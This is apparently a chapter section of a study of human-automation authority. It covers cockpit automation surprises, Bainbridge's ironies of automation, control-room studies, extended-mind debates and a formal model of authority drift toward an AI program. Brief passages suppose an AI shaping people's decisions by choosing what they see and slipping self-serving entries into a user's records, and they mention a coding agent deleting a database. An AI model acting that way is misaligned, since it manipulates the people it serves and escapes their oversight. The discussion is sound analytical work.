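If gaps in understanding are one condition for surprise, the size of those gaps matters. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave each of 202 airline pilots written descriptions of three events, from a set of five, in which a properly working system had behaved unexpectedly. They asked the pilots for every explanation they could think of, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable. They accepted any explanation that named an accurate cause, even if the pilot did not say how that cause had produced the event.

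| Event | Explanation | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft overshoots the radio beam that leads to the runway | The turn was too sharp for the bank angle the system uses | 83.1% (74 of 89) |
| The pilot enters a new, lower altitude, but the aircraft keeps climbing | The system had begun to capture the old altitude and did not respond to new entries | 49.4% (44 of 89) |
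| The pilot commands a turn just after take-off, but the aircraft flies straight on | The system does not allow the turn below a certain height | 48.3% (86 of 178) |
| The aircraft does not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | The change left a gap in the stored flight plan | 29.2% (26 of 89) |
| The aircraft crosses a point in its descent at the wrong height | It could not meet the restriction from its position, height and speed, and the calculation is hidden from the pilot | 21.3% (19 of 89) |

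(The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but 19 and 86 are the numbers of pilots in the results table and not percentages.)

Pilots did best on the overshoot, which can also happen in manual flight if the pilot turns towards the beam too late. The events in the middle of the table have no equivalent in manual flight. The two hardest events depend on how the flight computer stores and uses data that the pilot cannot easily see.

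Neither rank, flying hours nor the source of a pilot's automation training detectably predicted how well the pilot explained the events, although the captains had flown an average of 10,854 hours and the first officers 2,418. Pilots who considered the flight computer predictable gave better explanations overall. This could mean that confidence helps people learn the system, or that people who understand it find it more predictable.

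The second event in the table is the most relevant to authority. The pilot gave a legitimate instruction through the proper control, but the aircraft kept climbing. During that time, a rule written by a designer had more effect on the altitude than the person in command did.

Mauro and colleagues measured what pilots could explain on paper, sometimes about equipment their own aircraft did not have. Pilots may have learned to expect behaviour they cannot explain, and on a busy approach they may be surprised even by behaviour they understand well enough to explain. The researchers attribute the low scores to the complexity of the automation, but the harder events also involved more hidden information, so the questionnaire cannot separate the effects of the two.

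### Bainbridge's ironies

Training departments told Woods and Sarter that new automation gave pilots more to learn, while airlines were under pressure to shorten their courses. Bainbridge's short paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) had described the underlying problem 15 years earlier. It deals mainly with industrial plants that run continuous processes, though some of its examples come from aircraft. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a result that is the direct opposite of what people expected.

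The argument begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, they have to watch the automatic system and take over if it goes wrong.

Laboratory studies have found that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Managers may ask the operator to write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

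Even a fully attentive operator would have difficulty checking the computer's decisions, and Bainbridge calls the monitor's task impossible. The plant uses a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account, so the operator cannot repeat its reasoning as it works and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the managers installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the job, it is unclear why they should trust that judgment to detect the computer's errors.

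A skilled operator changes the output of a plant with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots one way and then the other. These skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly expert operator who has only been monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. If the output starts to swing, he will also find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his last correction.

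Knowledge fades in the same way. An operator who has not been controlling the process also has no detailed picture of its current state. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way.

Operators are called on to take over when something is already wrong. They then need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but they have had less practice and face a heavier workload. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the largest investment in training.

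Authority can shift to the machine in this way without any change in the machine, and without anyone deciding that it should have final authority. The operators keep the right to override it, but they become less able to use that right well because they seldom need to. Bainbridge also worried that, while many of the people monitoring plants in 1983 had once controlled them by hand, their successors would not have those skills.

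The paper also gives evidence that people do not always defer to automation. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that people let a computer make most of the assignments when the workload was light, but overrode it much more often when the workload was heavy. In another study, computer advice made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the advice added work.

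Bainbridge reviewed other people's findings rather than tracking how quickly a group of operators lost their skills. Researchers have since measured such losses, including among people who use AI. General findings about practice plausibly apply to a particular control room, but how much skill its operators lose depends on how often they still control the process by hand. Bainbridge therefore proposes that operators control it by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if this is impossible. If operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods they can follow and work at a pace they can keep up with, even where this is less efficient.

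Automatic systems should also make their failures obvious. A controller that keeps compensating for a developing fault can hold the readings steady, hiding the fault from operators until it is too late to correct.

### Control rooms where people watch each other

In some control rooms, the difficult coordination is between people. In *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, Heath and Luff (1991) studied the London Underground's Bakerloo Line control room through observation, interviews, and audio and video recordings. A controller manages the gaps between trains and changes the timetable when there are delays. An information assistant at the same desk makes announcements to passengers. Both can see pictures from platform cameras and a long diagram with lights that show each train's position.

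The controller and the assistant have separate jobs and often coordinate them without speaking to each other directly. The assistant overhears the controller calling a driver, infers what is about to happen and makes the announcement. The controller mutters numbers while revising the timetable, which lets the assistant follow the changes. In *Control Rooms*, an overview of such studies, Martin adds that controllers phrase their calls to drivers so that the assistant can use them, and sometimes look pointedly at the diagram.

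In one incident, a controller on the telephone was missing a serious problem on the train line. The assistant glanced rapidly back and forth between the diagram and a monitor to attract the controller's attention. Heath and Luff interpret such signals as a way of correcting a colleague without intruding on the colleague's role. The assistant influenced what the controller noticed, but the controller still made the decision about the trains. Heath and Luff warn that if each person had a separate screen, colleagues could no longer learn anything from each other's glances. *Configuring Awareness* (Heath, Svensson and colleagues, 2002) later described people in several kinds of workplace who act in ways designed to be noticed by others without interrupting them.

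An ambulance control room is a closer comparison with automation, because software there recommends what to do. For *The Interactional Affordances of Technology*, Martin, Bowers and Wastell spent about 40 person-days between April and October 1996 with the staff of a British ambulance service covering some 2.5 million people. Four dispatchers each looked after one part of the region, and two supervisors oversaw all of it.

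When a dispatcher selects an incident, the software lists the ambulances from the nearest stations and marks the nearest free one in blue. Engineers' scales would grade this as modest automation, since the software makes a suggestion and a person acts on it. Dispatchers often send the blue ambulance, but doing so might leave a whole district without cover. The crew might also be near the end of a shift, have just come from a harrowing accident, or be on the wrong side of a motorway. Martin and colleagues found no natural end to the list of such considerations, and argue that accepting the software's choice without attending to them would be negligent.

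The dispatchers know what the suggestion is based on and many relevant things it leaves out. That puts them in a much better position than Bainbridge's monitor, who cannot follow the computer's reasoning. But the study doesn't measure how often they rejected the blue ambulance, or how much thought they gave it when they accepted. If a dispatcher sends the nearest vehicle most of the time, this could be because it is usually the right one or because she usually accepts the suggestion. The difference matters most on a busy night, when she has more competing needs to weigh and less time.

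Supervisors relieve some of this pressure by taking incidents over. One supervisor told a dispatcher whose back was turned, "I've got that Moss-way job", and the dispatcher acknowledged it with a small glance. That completed the handover, with far less ceremony than on the Palau. It worked because both could see the incident on their screens and would see its status change.

Coordination was not always so smooth. The room was noisy and a remark could be meant for any of several people, so staff who needed help would sigh, mutter, nudge a neighbour or finally shout. Martin and colleagues contrast this with the quiet teamwork that Heath and Luff reported, and suggest that the number of people is part of the reason, since in a pair it is obvious whom a gesture is for.

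### Whether others can see what comes next

These settings differ in how much each component reveals about what it is doing and what it will do next. A speed marker has no next step, but anyone who knows the routine can often easily predict a colleague's, even from poor information.

Suchman (1997), in *Centers of Coordination*, gives an example from an airline's operations room at an American airport. A pilot who had just landed reported that another aircraft was occupying his gate. The worker responsible for tracking flights checked a video picture of the gate, a paper log and an information screen. The other flight should have left ten minutes earlier. On the video she saw that the ground crew had pulled the passenger stairs away, and she told the pilot that, "hopefully", the aircraft should be leaving soon. She inferred the crew's intentions from what people normally do after they remove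 the stairs, since nobody had told her what the crew intended. Her "hopefully" allowed for the chance that they would not follow the usual sequence.

Pilots find it harder to make this kind of inference about an autoflight system. Hutchins reports that the mode displays have been compared to a keyhole through which the crew peeks at the automation. Older cockpits revealed some things by accident. In the Boeing 727, a wheel spun audibly when one pilot adjusted the aircraft's trim, or balance, so the other pilot knew without looking. Hutchins suggests adding sounds that signal when a mode has started.

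Automation does not have to be obscure, however. Boeing's map display has a green arc that shows where the aircraft will reach the altitude the pilot has selected. If the aircraft must descend to that altitude before a certain point, the pilot adjusts the rate of descent until the arc is between the aircraft and that point. A computer does the difficult arithmetic, but both pilots can see the predicted result and change it. The same cockpits also have the mode displays that Hutchins criticises, so the obscurity seems to depend more on display design than on automation.

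Crews can use procedures to make up for some hidden information. To reduce altitude errors, one airline required the pilot entering a new altitude to say it aloud and point to the figure until the other pilot had read it out. By Hutchins's count, this raised the opportunities to catch an error from four to eight. The procedure makes a pilot's instruction to the automation visible, but it does not show how the automation will carry it out.

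A display with less information can be more useful. The ambulance service had an electronic map of its vehicles, but the dispatchers kept it turned away from them and used a plain list of ambulances, colour-coded by status. The map showed only part of the region at a time, and the dispatchers would have had to search it for things they could see at a glance on the list.

The observations are consistent with automation holding effective authority for longer when people cannot see its next step, but they cannot show that visibility is the cause. An airliner's automation is harder to observe than a colleague on the Bakerloo Line, but it also acts faster, does more and follows rules that pilots only partly know. None of the researchers gave similar crews the same automation and varied only the display. The A320 simulation has the same problem because the aircraft's automation was both more autonomous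 and more tightly coupled, which may be why Sarter and Woods say only that these properties were "possibly" responsible.

In surveys, pilots can report only the surprises they noticed and remember, and the most worrying cases may be those that nobody noticed. A pilot's statement that he trusts the automation, or always checks it, is also weak evidence of what he would do if it were wrong. In *A Longitudinal Study of Automation Skill Acquisition in the Airbus A320 Aircraft*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward partly repeated an earlier survey of attitudes to automation. They found that hands-on experience changed these attitudes only slightly, and that the attitudes were more closely connected with the pilots' other beliefs.

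## Philosophical arguments over whether people and tools can form one agent

Researchers who study ships, cockpits and control rooms often treat several people and their tools as one system. Philosophers have asked whether such a system can also be an agent, with goals and actions of its own. They mostly agree about what the crews did but disagree about what it takes to have a mind, or to act, so more observation is unlikely to answer the question.

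### Otto's notebook

In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape mentally, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) ask us to imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates the shapes. We would presumably call that process thinking, and they see no good reason not to call it thinking when it runs on a computer outside the skull.

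Their general rule is known as the parity principle. If something outside the head does a job that we would readily call cognitive had it happened inside, then it is part of the cognitive process. ("Cognitive" covers remembering, perceiving and reasoning, whether or not the person is conscious of them.)

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. A man internally identical to Otto who had written "51st Street" in his notebook would walk to 51st Street instead.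 They conclude that Otto is best seen as an extended system made up of his body and his notebook.

They think four features make the case convincing. Otto rarely acts without the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he accepts it automatically, and it is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. (They are less sure that the fourth is necessary.)

The third feature is deference, so the trust that helps make a tool part of someone's mind can also let the tool determine their decisions. This seems harmless in Otto's case, mainly because he wrote the entries himself.

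### Systems that have no centre

Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, contrasts the extended mind with his own approach, distributed cognition. The extended mind has a centre, the organism or its brain, from which cognition extends outwards, so Otto's extended mind is still Otto's. Distributed cognition does not assume a centre. Hutchins looks for centres and boundaries by examining where information flows most densely, and he expects some systems to have one centre, some several and some none.

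One of his examples is a queue. People standing in line form a public record of the order in which they arrived, so nobody has to memorise it, and the record changes when someone leaves. The queue does a job we would call remembering if one person did it, and it does so without anyone in a central role. But it has no goal apart from those of the people in it and whoever runs the counter, so a system can remember in this sense and still fall far short of agency.

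Clark and Hutchins disagree about whether an extended cognitive system must have a centre. Kiverstein and Newsome (2012), in *Socially distributed cognitive agency*, describe Clark as holding that such systems are always centred on a biological organism. That would mean every system belongs to somebody, whereas on Hutchins's view some belong to nobody in particular, though someone may still be in charge. On the Palau, for example, many people worked out the ship's position together, but one officer directed its movements.

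Hutchins also describes distributed cognition as a perspective that no experiment or observation could prove or disprove. Describing a crew this way is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the crew is an agent.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, finds four separate claims in Hutchins's approach. (A socio-technical system is an organised group of people together with their tools.)

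1. **Ethnography.** Cognitive science has a poor account of what minds do in everyday life, and researchers can improve it by watching people at work.
2. **Computation.** A socio-technical system creates, transforms and passes on representations, which makes it a computational system, and cognitive science should study it as a unit.
3. **Extended cognition.** A person's cognitive processes can include things outside the body.
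4. **Agency.** The whole system can have a form of agency, and can itself remember, perceive and reason.

A person can accept some of these and reject others. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, two critics of the extended mind whom Blomberg cites, grant that a navigation team computes but hold that cognition, as a matter of fact, happens only in brains. Hutchins accepts all four and attributes perception, memory and even confirmation bias to the navigation team as a whole.

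Blomberg argues that the reasons for accepting the third claim do not carry over straightforwardly to the fourth. Even if a notebook can be part of Otto's mind, ten sailors and a chart may not be parts of one larger mind.

The argument about Otto concerns how far a person's existing mind extends. Applied to a navigation team, it gives up to ten extended minds that overlap at the chart, but not an eleventh that belongs to the team.

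Clark also supports the third claim by arguing that practice integrates a person and a tool in two ways. The brain learns to rely on the tool's information being available, and a skilled user stops noticing the tool and attends to the task through it. A team might be integrated in the first way, but the second involves having an experience, and few people would say that a team has experiences. Blomberg leaves open whether the first is enough on its own.

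A defender of Hutchins could also argue indirectly that scientists have to study the whole bridge because each sailor's extended thinking depends so heavily on its surroundings. Blomberg replies that this fails if "depends heavily" means "exchanges a lot of information", because everything the sailor depends on heavily is then already part of his extended mind. What remains outside is only loosely connected to him and gives no reason to widen the unit further. Blomberg allows that a better account of dependence might rescue the argument.

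### The telephone circuit

The bandwidth criterion places a system's boundary where the flow of information drops. Blomberg traces it to the philosopher John Haugeland, who built on work by Herbert Simon. The parts of one component exchange a great deal of information in ways that are hard to specify, while separate components exchange much less, through a well-defined connection called an interface. If the navigation team is a single cognitive system, it should therefore have no narrow interfaces dividing it.

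The navigation team has a bottleneck in the telephone circuit between the bearing takers and the people at the chart. A bearing is one of 360 whole numbers, so it carries at most log₂ 360, or about 8.5 bits. The team takes a fix from three bearings every three minutes, so the bearings carry at most about 25.5 bits per fix, or roughly 0.14 bits per second. Landmark names and occasional queries add to this, but the total is still tiny compared with what passes between a bearing taker's eyes, his hands and the sight as he swings it onto a landmark.

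The criterion therefore puts one boundary around each bearing taker and his sight, and another around the people and tools at the chart. Hutchins would accept part of this result, since he describes the bearing taker, the compass scale and the hairline as a functional system that exists for a moment and is replaced by another as the task proceeds. But a series of short-lived systems is a poor candidate for a single agent that brings a ship into port.

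The team's defenders can reject the criterion instead, as Clark does. A notebook also has a narrow connection to its reader, and Clark and Chalmers answer the objection that this disqualifies it with Lucy, an imaginary woman whose biological memory is only weakly linked to the rest of her brain. She retrieves the museum's address less efficiently than Inga does, but she still believes it. If narrow bandwidth does not disqualify Lucy's memory, it need not disqualify Otto's notebook or the telephone circuit.

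Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, draw the boundary by function, so a cognitive process includes whatever works together to carry it out, wherever it is. This includes the whole navigation team, but it is hard to know where the system ends. Giere, in *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, raises this problem using a particle accelerator he had studied in Indiana. The accelerator runs on electricity from a power station that burns coal from the western United States, and he doubts that the cognitive system extends to Montana. He proposes including only the features that make a scientifically relevant difference to the output. That is sensible, but it makes the boundary depend on what the investigator wants to explain.

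Neither way of drawing the boundary shows who has authority, because a message that carries very little information can decide the outcome. The order "right ten degrees rudder" determines where the ship goes. When a programmer types "y" to approve an agent's command, the reply carries at most one bit, but what happens to a database can depend on it.

### Whose representations?

The philosopher Robert Rupert, whose objections Blomberg reports, thinks cognitive science can explain everything in these cases without claiming that the mind extends into tools. In his view, thinking depends on tools far more than scientists used to suppose, but it takes place entirely in the head.

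Clark and Chalmers reply that it is simpler to explain Otto's actions by saying he believed the museum was on 53rd Street. The alternative is to say that he wanted to see the exhibition, believed the address was in his notebook, and found 53rd Street written there. They object that this takes "one step too many", since the notebook would turn up in the explanation of almost everything Otto does.

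The reply is weaker for a team, where the extra steps are often the ones we want to know about. To explain the 38 faulty lines on the Palau, Hutchins had to say who added which numbers and what each person left out. Saying only that the team miscalculated would be simpler, but it would omit most of what he discovered.

Rupert's second objection is to the claim that groups have minds. If a group has a mind, its representations must be mental, but the pencil lines on a chart seem to be merely conventional. They have meaning because sailors have learned to read them, and their effect is to prompt thoughts in individual sailors. A critic can add that the plotter knows where the ship is, and that there is no further knowledge to attribute to the team.

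Blomberg agrees that this is the minimum a group mind would need, and suggests a way to meet it. Psychologists distinguish what a person believes from the brain processing that makes the belief possible, which the person usually knows nothing about. Blomberg makes the same distinction for groups. A sailor understands a bearing, which also plays a part in the team's computation. A stronger case would be a system that computes with representations that none of its members has as such. What the members think and tell each other could not fully explain what that system does, so treating the whole as a kind of agent might have some benefit.

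Blomberg gives no example of such a system, and the navigation team is not an obvious one. Someone on the bridge can read every bearing, sum and line that the team uses. The men on the Palau did not notice the division of labour they had come to follow, but it was a pattern in their work, not a representation they computed with.

Machines meet the condition far more easily, which is a reason for caution. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers that its user never sees and could not interpret. A pocket calculator also works with patterns of ones and zeros that its user never thinks about, yet hardly anyone would say that an accountant and a calculator form a new agent. Hidden representations may show that an explanation has to include the machine, but they do not show that the person and machine together have a goal.

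### Cognition without knowledge

Giere accepts that instruments are parts of a cognitive system. He says that "Who is gathering the data?" is a badly framed question about the accelerator, because the accelerator, detectors, computers and physicists gather it together. But in later work, which Vaesen examines in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, Giere restricts belief and knowledge to the people in the system. A person with a computer can multiply two ten-digit numbers, and the pair is a cognitive system because of what it produces, but it would be odd to say that the pair forgot the answer or regretted forgetting it.

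Vaesen doubts that one can stop there. Take the Hubble Space Telescope, and suppose that its overall function is to produce knowledge about the universe. Its work has four steps:

1. The telescope captures data.
2. It sends the data to Earth.
3. Computers put the data into a form that people can read.
4. Something turns the data into knowledge.

If only people can know things, the fourth step takes place inside a scientist. But that step then performs the function of the whole system, and in a genuine system no single part does that, just as no single part of a watch keeps time. Vaesen concludes that Giere has described two systems, an instrument that produces data and a scientist who produces knowledge, which is the traditional picture Giere set out to replace. On Giere's assumptions, even if the machinery wrote a brilliant report on the age of the universe, there would be no knowledge until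 a scientist approved it.

In his reply, *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound*, Giere says that Vaesen has misread the parity principle, which Giere rejects in any case. He describes scientific cognition as centred on people but not confined to them.

Vaesen's argument has less force against a similar restriction on agency. The captain can choose the port while the crew and instruments do most of the work of getting there. That choice is clearly only part of the process, so the restriction doesn't split the process into two systems. Vaesen's own summary of Hutchins allows for this division, since in it the captain sets the goals and the whole system navigates. The division fits machines that only carry out instructions, but it would need to change if a machine also began to choose goals.

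### Too much mind or too little

Button thinks Hutchins's ethnography would be just as convincing without his cognitive science. Sociologists had long studied how people with different duties coordinate their work, and had done so without calling the group a computer.

The best answer to Button comes from cockpit design. When manufacturers replaced the round airspeed dial with a moving tape on a screen, they unintentionally removed the features that let pilots judge their speed at a glance. Hollan and colleagues argue that the designers lacked a theoretical language for describing what the old dial had done. Tracing representations through the cockpit supplied that language. This is a good reason to study how information moves between people and tools, but doing so doesn't require believing that the cockpit is an agent.

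Latour, by contrast, argues that Hutchins does not go far enough. In the review symposium by Keller and Bazerman, he praises Hutchins for moving so much thinking out of the head. He compares the thinker who remains to a well-organised executive's empty desk, because other people and things now do all the work. But he objects that Hutchins still sometimes writes as if the mind were separate from a ready-made world. Latour would distribute the thinking further, to the engineers and map makers who placed the landmarks. He also warns that better evidence will not persuade most psychologists, because in his view psychology exists to put thinking inside individuals who can be held responsible for it.

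Latour's picture is a useful corrective to the idea that skill resides in one clever navigator, but it is less helpful for understanding authority. An executive with an empty desk can still dismiss the people who hold the files, who cannot dismiss the executive. A description that follows representations from one medium to the next can easily miss this difference in power, because it may not affect any particular calculation.

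### When a group decides what its members reject

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the idea of group agents on other grounds, most fully in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as something that has representations of how things are, motivations about how things should be, and the capacity to act on both. A group can qualify if it is organised well enough to keep its judgments consistent. This is harder than it sounds, as an invented example shows.

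Three harbour officials must decide whether a ship may enter port. They agree that it may enter only if the water is deep enough and the wind is safe.

| Official | Is the water deep enough? | Is the wind safe? | May the ship enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each official is consistent, but as a group they are not, because majorities accept each condition and reject what follows from the two together. If the officials vote on the two conditions and decide by the results, the ship enters, although two of the three think it should not. If they vote only on the final question, the ship stays out.

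List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. If members may hold any consistent views and the group must always reach complete and consistent judgments, no procedure can both treat all members alike and decide every question in the same way. To stay consistent, a group must therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit take this as a reason to regard the group as an agent in its own right, because nobody can infer its view on a question from its members' views on that question.

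The example also shows how much power choosing a procedure can give someone. A chair who knows how the officials will vote can let the ship in or keep it out by choosing which questions they vote on. The board may still be an agent even though one member determines what it does.

When one person and one machine disagree, there is no majority, so they need another rule, and people often divide the questions between them. Suppose an official and a program are deciding whether a ship may enter a harbor, which requires deep enough water and safe wind. The official thinks the water is deep enough but the wind is dangerous. The program's output is that the water is too shallow but the wind is safe. Either of them alone would keep the ship out. But if the official decides about the water and the program decides about the wind, both answers are yes and the ship enters.

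So the result carries over in one respect, since a person and a machine can together reach a decision that neither would have reached alone. This probably does not make them a group agent, because List and Pettit's groups also pursue goals over time, and notice and repair their own inconsistencies. Two components that answer separate questions and never compare results do neither. A person and a program would be a better candidate if they kept a shared record of their aims and consulted it when a new decision conflicted with an old one.

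### AI as part of the self

In a 2025 article in *Nature Communications*, "Extending minds with generative AI", Clark argues that people have always built hybrid thinking systems out of their brains and outside resources, and that working with AI continues this practice.

Someone who consults an AI assistant about everything shares the first two of Otto's four features, because the assistant is always there and easy to use. The fourth is a problem because Otto wrote down only what he had already accepted, while an assistant produces sentences that its user has never seen before. This makes the third, automatic acceptance, much riskier than it was for Otto. A user who checks each answer is safer, but by these standards the assistant is less clearly part of that user's mind.

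Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, go further than Clark and Chalmers. They want researchers to model AI as part of the self, and to treat alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) as a property of the person and the AI together. In their view, the two should regulate each other, with people responsible for goals and value judgments and the AI for tasks such as finding patterns in large amounts of information. They warn that an AI which selects what people see and how choices appear can shape a decision before anyone deliberates about it. The person then keeps "nominal control" while the AI influences how they understand the problem, which would become authority drift if that influence went far enough to settle decisions.

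They answer three objections. The first is that AI systems produce output by statistics and have no real goals. They reply that their theory is about how the interaction affects people's thinking, so they need not decide whether the AI has real goals. The second is that existing methods of supervising automation are enough. They think these methods fail once a tool changes the habits of thought people would use to supervise it. The third is that people and machines are too different to coordinate properly. They reply that people often coordinate well with others who contribute very different things.

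These replies support studying the person and the AI together, but they do much less to show that the two are one self. If the AI is part of me, it is unclear who the other party is when we regulate each other. Gutoreva and colleagues sometimes describe a single unit and sometimes two different kinds of cognitive agent, and their proposals for keeping people in charge make more sense on the second description. They acknowledge that nobody has directly validated the framework and that claims based mainly on chatbots may not hold for agents that work through long tasks.

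Tools are most likely to pursue goals their users did not set during long tasks. Otto's notebook has no goals. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into it, and leave the question open. A program with its own goal could add such entries itself and choose them to serve that goal.

Clark and Chalmers allow that other people, such as an accountant, can hold some of a person's beliefs. Suppose the accountant moves a client's savings into a fund that pays the accountant a commission. The accountant may still hold the client's beliefs about the savings, but it would be strange to say that the client decided to move the money. Two agents can share a store of beliefs and still have separate goals. When those goals conflict, we need to know whose goal prevailed, and describing the pair as one agent makes that harder to see.

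This applies to AI even if no program has desires in the full human sense. Authority depends on whether the program keeps steering towards a result the person did not choose, and whether the person can notice and stop it.

### What depends on the answer

Whether people and tools can form one agent doesn't determine how authority is divided between them. A system can be one agent even when its parts have very unequal authority, as in most companies. If Grigorev and his coding agent formed a single agent on the night he lost the database, then that agent deleted it, but we would still have to ask which of them proposed the command and which could have stopped it. Settling the dispute also wouldn't tell us how widely to look for causes. Rupert could include the state file in his explanation as readily as Hutchins could, though he would call it a prop.

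The dispute matters to anyone who wants to correct a system by correcting its members. If a whole can pursue or decide something that none of its members would choose, giving each member good goals and good judgment may not be enough. The harbour official and the program both had the right aim, and either would have kept the ship out if asked the final question.

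## Formal models of authority and influence

In the harbour example, the questions were divided between the official and the program in advance. In real work, who decides what often depends on how much each side knows and how hard the person tries to check. Formal models represent these quantities as numbers, so we can work out what happens when one changes.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have long used a scale to describe how work is divided between a person and a computer. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, set out ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then tells the person, and at level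 10 it acts without regard to the person.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied a scale of automation levels separately to four functions: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can therefore be highly automated in one function and hardly at all in another. They offered the framework to help designers decide what to automate and how far.

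A level describes what the design allows each side to do. The ambulance software that marks the nearest vehicle in blue is at about level 4, whether the dispatcher weighs each suggestion or always accepts it. At level 5, a person might start by studying every proposal and gradually come to click "approve" without reading. Effective authority would then have moved, but the level would be the same. The categories that Zhang and colleagues use for creative AI systems, from passive tools to cooperative partners, have the same limitation.

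The scales may not even be good predictors of how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with the researcher Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

### A manager who can always say no

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) use differences in information to explain why people with the right to decide ("formal authority") often lack control over the decision ("real authority"). A boss can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but she has little reason to if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

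Imagine a hospital's purchasing manager who has to choose a supplier for each order, and a program that proposes one. The manager is the principal in the model and the program is the agent. Four quantities matter:

- E is the probability that the manager finds out which supplier is best for the hospital. She can raise it by working harder.
- e is the probability that the program finds the supplier that best fits its own criteria.
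- a is the probability that these are the same supplier.
- B is the benefit to the manager of getting the right supplier. The program's choice is worth nothing to her if it is a different one.

Some of the other suppliers are so bad that she would rather place no order than pick one at random.

If the manager knows the best supplier, she chooses it, whatever the program proposes. If she doesn't, she accepts any proposal it makes, because the proposal may be right and at worst gains her nothing. The program therefore decides when she is uninformed and it has found something, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. If neither has found anything, she places no order.

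To see how hard she will work, suppose that her effort costs her cE²/2, so that each further bit of certainty costs more than the last. (Aghion and Tirole allow many other cost functions.) Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eaB − cE²/2

A small increase in E brings her B more often, but it also replaces some orders on which the program would have given her B anyway, a fraction ae of them. Setting the extra benefit, B(1 − ae), equal to the extra cost, cE, gives her best effort:

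E = (B/c)(1 − ae)

The better the program is, and the more its criteria match hers, the less she checks. The table shows how often each side decides when B/c = 0.8 and the program's ability is taken as given.

| Case | Manager decides | Program decides | Right supplier | Manager overrules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak program (e = 0.2), a = 0.9 | 66% | 7% | 72% | 1.3% |
| Strong program (e = 0.95), a = 0.9 | 12% | 84% | 87% | 1.1% |
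| Strong program, a = 0.3 | 57% | 41% | 69% | 38% |
| Strong program, manager believes a = 0.9 but it is 0.3 | 12% | 84% | 37% | 8% |

The program's share of the decisions rises from 7% in the first row to 84% in the second. The manager has not formally given up any authority and could still reject any order. This is authority drift, and it happens without laziness or error on her part. She also gets the right supplier more often and with less work, so drift can leave the person who loses authority better off.

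The last column shows that the change would be hard to spot. An auditor who counted overruled orders would find about one in a hundred both before and after. The share of the program's proposals that are overruled falls from about 7% to 1%, but it would also fall if the proposals had become more suitable. Aghion and Tirole give another reason not to measure real authority this way, which is that subordinates may not make proposals they expect to be refused.

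These percentages follow from invented inputs. They show that authority can drift when everyone behaves sensibly, but not how often it does.

### When the manager is wrong about the program

If only 30% of the program's choices suit the hospital and the manager knows it, she keeps checking, with an effort of 57%, even though the program is just as good at finding what it looks for. How much authority moves to a capable component therefore depends on trust as well as capability.

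In the last row of the table, she wrongly believes the program is well matched to her, so she checks as little as she would if it were. The program settles 84% of the orders, but 70% of those go to a supplier she would not have chosen. She expects to get the right supplier 87% of the time but gets it 37% of the time. If she had known the program was not well matched, she would have got the right supplier 69% of the time.

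She might discover the mistake. In about 11 orders out of 100, she has found the best supplier herself and the program has also made a proposal. If her belief were right, she and the program would disagree on about one of these, but they actually disagree on about eight. A manager who keeps a tally should soon become suspicious, provided the orders she studies are typical of the rest. But the more she trusts the program, the fewer orders she studies, and if she stops altogether, she will have no more comparisons that could reveal the mistake.

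### Where the model fits AI badly

Aghion and Tirole had in mind human subordinates, who may prefer a project because it helps their careers or is less work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats an artificial agent as having no interests of its own, but gives two other reasons it may depart from what the principal wants. The principal cannot write down the whole objective, and the agent may act on information the principal never sees and would have rejected, such as a vendor's web page. So *a* can be low even without a conflict of interest. For example, the hospital's program might rank suppliers by price because nobody told it that late deliveries are dangerous.

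The model also treats *a* as fixed and known. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that an AI agent may keep learning after someone delegates a task to it. A correct estimate by the manager could therefore become wrong within months.

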